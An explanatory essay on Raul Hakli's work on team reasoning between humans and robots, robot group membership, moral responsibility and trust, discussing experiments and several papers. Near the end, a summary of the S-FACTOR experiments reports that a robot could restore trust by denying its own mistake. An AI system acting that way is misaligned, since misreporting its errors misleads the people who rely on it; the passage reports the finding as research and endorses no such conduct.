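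The fifth step can lead the robot to help the human without a separate rule for helping. If the human takes longer than expected to place a block, the robot looks for a new best plan and may find that holding the tower steady is better for the group than waiting.

Hakli contrasts this with I-mode planning, in which each agent first makes the plan that best serves its own goals and intentions while contributing to the shared goal, and the agents then adjust their plans until they fit together. The difference can be hard to see, since a group's plan also has to come from somebody's suggestion. Hakli and Mäkelä explain it with Bratman's distinction between a plan as a recipe and a plan as a commitment. A person can have a plan for roasting lamb without intending to roast any. In we-mode planning, members offer recipes, and nobody is committed to one until the group accepts it. Tuomela's "bulletin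 board" works this way, with members posting proposals that the others accept or reject. A group can use it to plan without agreeing in advance on how to rate plans, but it requires more communication.

In his *Response to Raul Hakli’s and Pekka Mäkelä’s critical paper*, Tuomela accepted the criticism, remarking that "my theory is not a finished theory", and found the account of we-mode planning acceptable. He did not accept that intentions are plans, because someone can work out how to travel from Helsinki to Timbuktu without intending to go. He also asked Hakli and Mäkelä to separate the group level more clearly from the level of its members, and to give examples of how a group would assign tasks rationally.

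Tuomela's most interesting disagreement is about the hardware shop, where members decide independently with only shared values or intentions to guide them. He did not think this was a typical case of the we-mode, because members usually also share a history and an ethos, his term for a group's central goals and values, which help them find the right combination. If he is right, Hakli's method describes groups that share unusually little, but that may suit robots. A newly delivered robot has no history with its partner, so it will often have to rely on little more than a shared goal and a way of rating plans.

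### Working with a human partner

Hakli intends the method for situations where the human and the robot share a goal, rate plans the same way and can observe each other's actions. The members may also have private goals, but they must be able to put them aside. He suspects this will be harder for people than for robots, because engineers can design robots to act in the we-mode.

Even when all this holds, two plans may be equally good. For example, the human and the robot might both be able to place the final pyramid. One of them can then start, and the other, seeing this, drops the plan that no longer fits. If the two plans begin with the same action, they can put off the choice until the plans diverge. Hakli makes a similar proposal for a search party that comes to an obstacle. The robot could wait to see which way the human goes and then take the other side, or it could set off first and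 rely on her to understand. He thinks having the robot go first may sometimes be more efficient, because robots may be faster at finding the best combination of actions while people are better at recognising intentions. But if both reach for the pyramid at the same moment, they still need a rule for who gives way.

A human and a robot can use the method in two ways. They can form a group and decide together how to choose plans, which requires the robot to communicate in simple language or through some other interface. Or the robot can simulate the group's reasoning. Its programmers give it a way of rating plans, and it predicts that the human will follow the plan it rates highest. If she does something else, it looks for the best plan that fits what she has already done and adjusts its ratings to predict her better next time. This does not settle whether the robot is really a member of a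 group, and the human does not have to think of it as one.

It is hard for a robot to know when to adjust its ratings of plans. If the human picks up the wrong brick, she may rate plans differently from the robot, or she may have made a mistake. The robot should change its ratings only in the first case. Hakli suggests, as future work, that a robot should learn from systematic deviations. This would help because mistakes are less likely to form a pattern.

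Hakli calls the method "merely a sketch" and reports no trial with a robot. No later implementation appears to have been published. Other researchers have continued to develop human-aware planning, in which a robot plans its own actions while taking into account what people may do. Hakli classed the versions he knew as I-mode planning because they kept the robot's and the human's plans strictly separate. *A Human-Aware Task Planner Explicitly Reasoning About Human and Robot Decision, Action* describes a later planner that emulates how a person decides, acts and reacts, but still treats the robot as controllable and the person as uncontrollable. Such a robot does not have to assume that its partner shares its goals, which makes it safer with strangers. Hakli's robot should work better with people who do think as a team.

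### Whether people reason this way

Hakli expects people to find a team-reasoning robot familiar and predictable, because there is some evidence that people reason this way too. Much of that evidence comes from two experiments by Colman and colleagues with 81 participants, mostly students, who played for real money. Nearly everyone chooses High in Hi-Lo, but standard game theory also allows that choice, so the experimenters used games with a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that paid both players more.

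In the first experiment, participants read short stories and chose how to divide money between themselves and an unknown partner. When the story was about collecting for charity, 59% chose the option with the largest total, £5 for themselves and £6 for the partner, while 35% chose the one that was best for themselves, £6 for themselves and £4 for the partner. When it was about a campaign against genetically modified crops, the figures were 49% and 36%. But when it was about a prize draw, 23% chose the largest total and 54% chose what was best for themselves, and a story about poker gave a similar result. Whether people reason as a team seems to depend heavily on what they think they are doing.

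Sugden objected in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* (2008) that this experiment cannot distinguish team reasoning from ordinary goodwill. The charity option adds the most to the total whatever the partner does, so someone who wants the total to be large will choose it even without reasoning as part of a team.

The second experiment avoids this problem by using five games without stories, each with three options. The last column of the table below, which is not from the paper, gives the option with the highest average payoff against a partner who chooses at random.

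| Game | Chose team option | Chose Nash option | Chose third option | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Nash |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% | Team and third tie |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% | Team |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% | Nash |

In every game, more than half chose the team option, although its lead over the Nash option was not statistically significant in games 2 and 5. Between 76% and 88% of those who chose it expected their partner to do the same. If they were right, they could have earned a pound more by choosing something else, so they do not seem to have been maximising their own winnings.

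Sugden's explanation is that some participants were team reasoners while others reasoned as cognitive hierarchy theory describes. In a simple version of that theory, some people choose the best reply to a partner who picks at random, others choose the best reply to those people, and so on. The last column fits this explanation well. The team option did far better in game 4, where it is also the best reply to a random partner, than in any other game. In games 1, 2 and 5, the most popular alternative was the best reply to a random partner.

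In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule later designed games in which team reasoning and replying to a random partner lead to different choices, and the results did not fit the second explanation. Other experiments have given mixed results, and people may reason differently in different situations. Hakli said in his 2016 talk that people's behaviour in coordination problems matches what team reasoning predicts, but that we do not know whether they choose by team reasoning, or by explicit reasoning at all. He thinks the theory may still be useful for making robots behave as people do.

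For that purpose, how people reason matters less than whether they make the choice the robot expects. At the table with the bricks, a person who thinks the robot is equally likely to take the brick or wait will wait. A team-reasoning robot will also wait, because it expects her to take the brick. It then has to notice that she has not moved, plan again and take the brick itself. This gives the pair 3 instead of the 2 they get while both wait.

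## Can a robot be a member of a group?

A robot that uses Hakli's planning method looks for the plan that is best for the group and does its own part in it. In the full we-mode, members also have a collective commitment, so each owes it to the others to take part. Engineers can program a robot to rank plans for a group, but it is much less clear how they could program it to have such an obligation.

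Suppose a search party takes a robot to look for a lost hiker. The robot could be a tool, like a drone that one of the searchers steers, or a participant that knows the plan, chooses a stretch of forest nobody has covered and changes course when a searcher falls behind. If it were a member, it would have an obligation to the others to finish its stretch, and they would have the standing to rebuke it for giving up.

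A robot can be an agent and still be a tool. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that some robots in some sense act and decide on their own, but sees them as agents that people use as instruments. Hakli's planning robot has a better claim to be a participant, because it works out its part from a plan for the whole group.

Membership is harder, mainly because of an argument that Hakli and Mäkelä make about moral responsibility. If nobody could fairly blame the robot for abandoning the search, it is hard to see what its commitment to the others would consist of.

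### Why it matters that people design robots

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä begin by comparing robots with groups. They find this comparison more useful than the usual one with animals, because groups resemble adult humans in their rational abilities and because people construct both groups and robots.

Mäkelä had already argued in 2007 that it is unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right. People set up a company for their own purposes, which become the core of its values. They also choose how it makes decisions. It may reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, as a court can when it votes on premises, but only because the members wanted a procedure that allows this. A company can act only through its members' intentional actions. The members therefore control both its values and its actions, so they are the ones responsible.

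This argument applies only partly to robots, because members never stop controlling their group, while a robot at some point begins to act without continuous human control.

Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency is supposed to require, including consciousness, emotions, critical reflection on one's own values, and social commitment. They grant this because when other philosophers point to a capacity that robots lack, such as the capacity to suffer, roboticists can always answer that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä still think these capacities might not be enough for moral agency, because it matters how the robot came to have them.

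They take this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines two colleagues in a philosophy department. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann and, when persuasion fails, hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her new values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. Since nothing in their present psychology separates them, the difference in autonomy must come from their histories.

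A robot differs from Beth in that it had no earlier values for anyone to override. Mele covers this with the case of a devil who creates an agent with its values already in place. The important question is whether the values are compelled. Roughly, a value or preference is compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it, even by deliberately creating conditions that would help, and did not arrange that inability itself.

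Hakli and Mäkelä apply this test to a robot's goals. Even a robot that learns to behave in ways that surprise its designers needs some goal before it can learn, or nothing would move it to act. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers give the robot a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the robot learns to act in ways that raise its score. This function guides everything the robot learns, and the robot seems unable to get rid of it. The goal is therefore compelled, which undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of that goal.

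So the robot in the search party might do everything a loyal member does, and even reflect on its loyalty and approve of it, but it would be loyal only in the way that Beth is industrious. Hakli and Mäkelä have already granted that the robot can make social commitments, so this shows at most that the others could not fairly blame it for breaking one. To conclude that the robot could not be a member, one must also assume that people owe each other something only if they can fairly blame each other for not doing it. Hakli seems to accept something like this, because in his "Social Bridges" talk he rules out social interaction with robots on similar grounds.

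### The comparison with upbringing

One could object that people do not choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only certain kinds of outside influence undermine autonomy. They imagine a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and kills for a living as a mercenary. After a few years he begins to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. His father shaped his values, but he was able to get rid of them. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we can even imagine the same story about a robot.

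The reply works for the values the son gave up, but people also have preferences they cannot give up. A baby does not choose to prefer company to solitude, and many adults could not lose that preference if they tried. Such preferences guide what a child later learns to value, much as a reward function guides a robot's learning. If these preferences do not undermine an adult's responsibility, Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why a reward function undermines a robot's.

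They can't consistently answer that nobody designed the baby, because they follow Mele in saying that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent.

Zacharus Gudmunsen, who has written the most direct reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, takes the opposite view on this point. In the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen agrees that an agent's history matters and that most designed agents lack autonomy. But Gudmunsen holds that an agent lacks autonomy over an action when the action's causal source, meaning the earlier factor on which it most reliably depends, is something another agent did. Engineers could avoid this by letting a robot's character emerge from artificial evolution, so that evolutionary forces rather than the engineers' choices were the source of its actions. In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible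 under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make them much harder to design. Some philosophers also reject the verdict on Beth, and hold that if she is now just like Ann in every relevant way, she is just as responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä therefore have to decide whether only another agent can compel a value. If so, a robot that evolved might escape their argument. If natural forces can also compel values, the argument might also apply to people. This problem was less serious in 2016, when they described their aim as finding support for a common intuition about robots, not settling whether robots can be responsible. It is more serious in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019), where they say that robots cannot be autonomous in the relevant sense because they are products of engineering.

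### Groups of people and robots

Suppose the robot skips a ravine because of something it learned in training, and the search party misses the hiker. None of the searchers knew the robot would do this or could have prevented it, so nobody seems to be to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some try to fill it by treating people and machines that act together as a hybrid agent that is responsible as a whole, with the machine bearing a share of the responsibility.

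Hakli and Mäkelä reject this, arguing that people and robots cannot form a collective agent that is morally responsible for its actions. They also argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. *Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018) had already examined three arguments for the opposing view, based on properties that come in degrees, responsibility gaps, and the idea that tools can extend a person's agency. It concludes that all three are invalid. The argument from responsibility gaps is the easiest to fault, since wanting someone to blame does not make the robot a suitable candidate.

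Hybrid groups may still exist and act, and they differ less from other groups than this may suggest. On Mäkelä's view, neither kind of group is responsible in its own right, and responsibility falls on individuals. Any member of an ordinary search party can be responsible, but in a hybrid one only the human members can.

This leaves room for the rival view in *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) that systems of people and machines can be genuine collective agents. The criteria are aligned goals, complementary abilities and stable interaction. A person and a robot who build a tower together by Hakli's method could probably meet all three. But the criteria do not include obligations, so a pair could meet them even if the robot owed the person nothing.

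A person who uses a machine does not always form a group with it. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen et al., 2025), which Hakli and Mäkelä co-wrote, discusses "AI-extenders", devices that carry out part of their user's thinking. It distinguishes an extended agent, written A[E], from a collective agent, written A+E. An AI-extender is not autonomous, so its user does not collaborate with it, and the two together are a single extended agent.

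Their examples involve hypothetical devices. Riku cannot recognise other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him take them into account, and he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where he was not before. Reko installs an assistant that schedules his tasks and drafts his messages. After a while his choices come from the device rather than from him, which undermines his status as a moral agent.

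If we apply this to membership, Riku and his helmet would count as one member of a committee, and the helmet might help him participate more fully. Reko's case is more troubling because, if he voted as his assistant advised, his vote would hardly be his own, even though no robot had joined the committee.

Telakivi and colleagues notice that we tend to count a helpful device as part of the agent and a harmful one as an outside force. They defend this by identifying the capacities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever provides them as part of the agent. In this paper, they count as a moral agent anyone who can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on the result. This fits poorly with the 2016 argument because they do not require that she acquired these abilities in the right way. The fully equipped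 robot in that argument would seem to qualify as a moral agent, unless choosing freely already depends on one's history.

### Whether a robot could help to form a group's view

Members also decide what their group believes. Hakli does not seem to have discussed whether a robot could do this, so what follows is an inference from his account of acceptance.

Acceptance requires using a claim as a premise, which a robot could easily do. It could rely on the claim that people eat too much starch when planning menus for the Food Committee, and disregard it when working for the Library Committee. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that most roboticists and many philosophers would grant robots beliefs, desires and intentions, and that robots can be said to make decisions.

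But someone who accepts a claim as a member must also stand by it in front of the others, who can criticize her if she doesn't. The robot's acceptance is therefore open to the same doubts as its commitment to a search. And even if the three human members accept the claim about starch, it does not follow in Hakli and Negri's logic that they and the robot accept it together.

The committee could still give the robot a decisive role. Hakli allows that a group's view may come from those with the authority to settle it, and the members might agree to adopt whatever the robot concludes about the college diet. The robot would then determine the committee's view, but that view would bind the committee only because its human members had agreed to the arrangement, just as they could have agreed to toss a coin.

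It is less certain that the committee would *know* anything by this method, because Hakli's account requires a group to be able to give reasons for its view. If nobody could explain how the robot reached its conclusion, the members could cite only its record of being right. That might be enough if the robot had often advised on college diets, but not if it were new.

### Trusting a robot and identifying with it

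Hakli and Mäkelä returned to the question of membership in August 2024, when they ran a workshop, published in 2025, on groups of people and robots. According to the programme, Aarhus University's *Robots in Groups*, their talk started from the claim that a group cannot coordinate smoothly unless its members trust each other. Each searcher needs beliefs about whether and why the others intend to take part, and about what they believe about everyone else. A team reasoner who does her part without checking on the others relies on such beliefs.

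They then asked whether robots could take part fully in we-mode action through team reasoning, and whether any philosophical account of trust allows for a trustworthy robot. They also asked what it would mean for outsiders to trust a group that includes robots. The abstract leaves these questions open, although in 2020 Hakli had denied that robots are proper objects of trust. He could keep that view and still explain how people coordinate with robots, because people can rely on things they do not trust in the full sense, as a searcher relies on a compass, which cannot betray her.

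Two other speakers built on Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about responsibility. Kamil Mamak, a philosopher and lawyer, takes it to imply that when a team of people and robots does harm, only the people are responsible. He asks how far this is acceptable if a robot prompted or reinforced the wrong decision, since research suggests that people who cooperate with robots may misjudge situations that could lead to harm. People could then take all the blame for mistakes that working with a robot helped cause.

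Tuomas Vesterinen, a philosopher of science, applies the argument to mental healthcare. A robot that takes over part of a clinician's role gains some of the role's influence, but Vesterinen argues that it cannot take over the role completely, because it is not a moral agent and cannot internalise the role as a person does. Its lack of moral agency also raises the question of who in the organisation is responsible. In the terms used above, the robot participates in the clinic's work without being a member of its staff.

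The human members also have to see the robot as one of them. A searcher who thinks of it as equipment does not include it when she asks what "we" should do. In *Joint Commitments and Group Identification in Human-Robot Interaction*, Salice and Michael (2017) argue that commitments make people more willing to rely on each other and keep them motivated to contribute. They propose solutions to five problems that roboticists might face in designing robots that can take part in commitments. But joint commitments involve a group, so people would also have to identify with a group that includes the robot, which raises further difficulties. Even if people did identify with such a group, that would settle how they see the robot but leave open whether it owes them anything.

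The project S-FACTOR provides some evidence about how people respond to a robot in their group. It ran from 2021 to 2024 under Seibt's leadership, with partners in Denmark, Sweden and Finland. Fifteen researchers from seven disciplines conducted a series of experiments in which a social robot guided a group through a task. NordForsk's *Facilitation Robotics for Teams Foundational Research on Group Processes in Human-Robot Ensembles*, the funder's summary, reports these results:

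- The robot's simulated good or bad mood spread to the people in the group, and a good mood could make them more creative.
- A charismatic way of speaking could also make groups more creative, but did not seem to increase trust in practical tasks.
- The robot could use its gaze to even out participation in groups whose members differed in skill.
- After a mistake, the robot could repair trust by justifying itself, denying the mistake or promising to improve.
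- In the most complex experiment, which resembled ordinary work, people kept a "critical distance" from the robot and followed their own inclinations about when to cooperate.

The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it does not show how strong these effects were. The experiments also do not test membership directly, because a group can follow a facilitator who is not a member. The most relevant result is that a promise from the robot helped to restore people's trust, although on Hakli and Mäkelä's view nobody could fairly blame the robot for breaking the promise.

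The University of Helsinki's *Funded RADAR projects* lists Hakli's group as the Finnish partner. NordForsk lists a 2026 volume on robophilosophy that he edited with Seibt and Marco Nørskov among the project's main outputs, but no experimental paper by him. The project also introduced the term "sociomorphing" for attributing to a robot the capacities needed to coordinate with it. People can do this without thinking of the robot as human, and Hakli's planning method requires only that the person working with the robot attribute these capacities to it.
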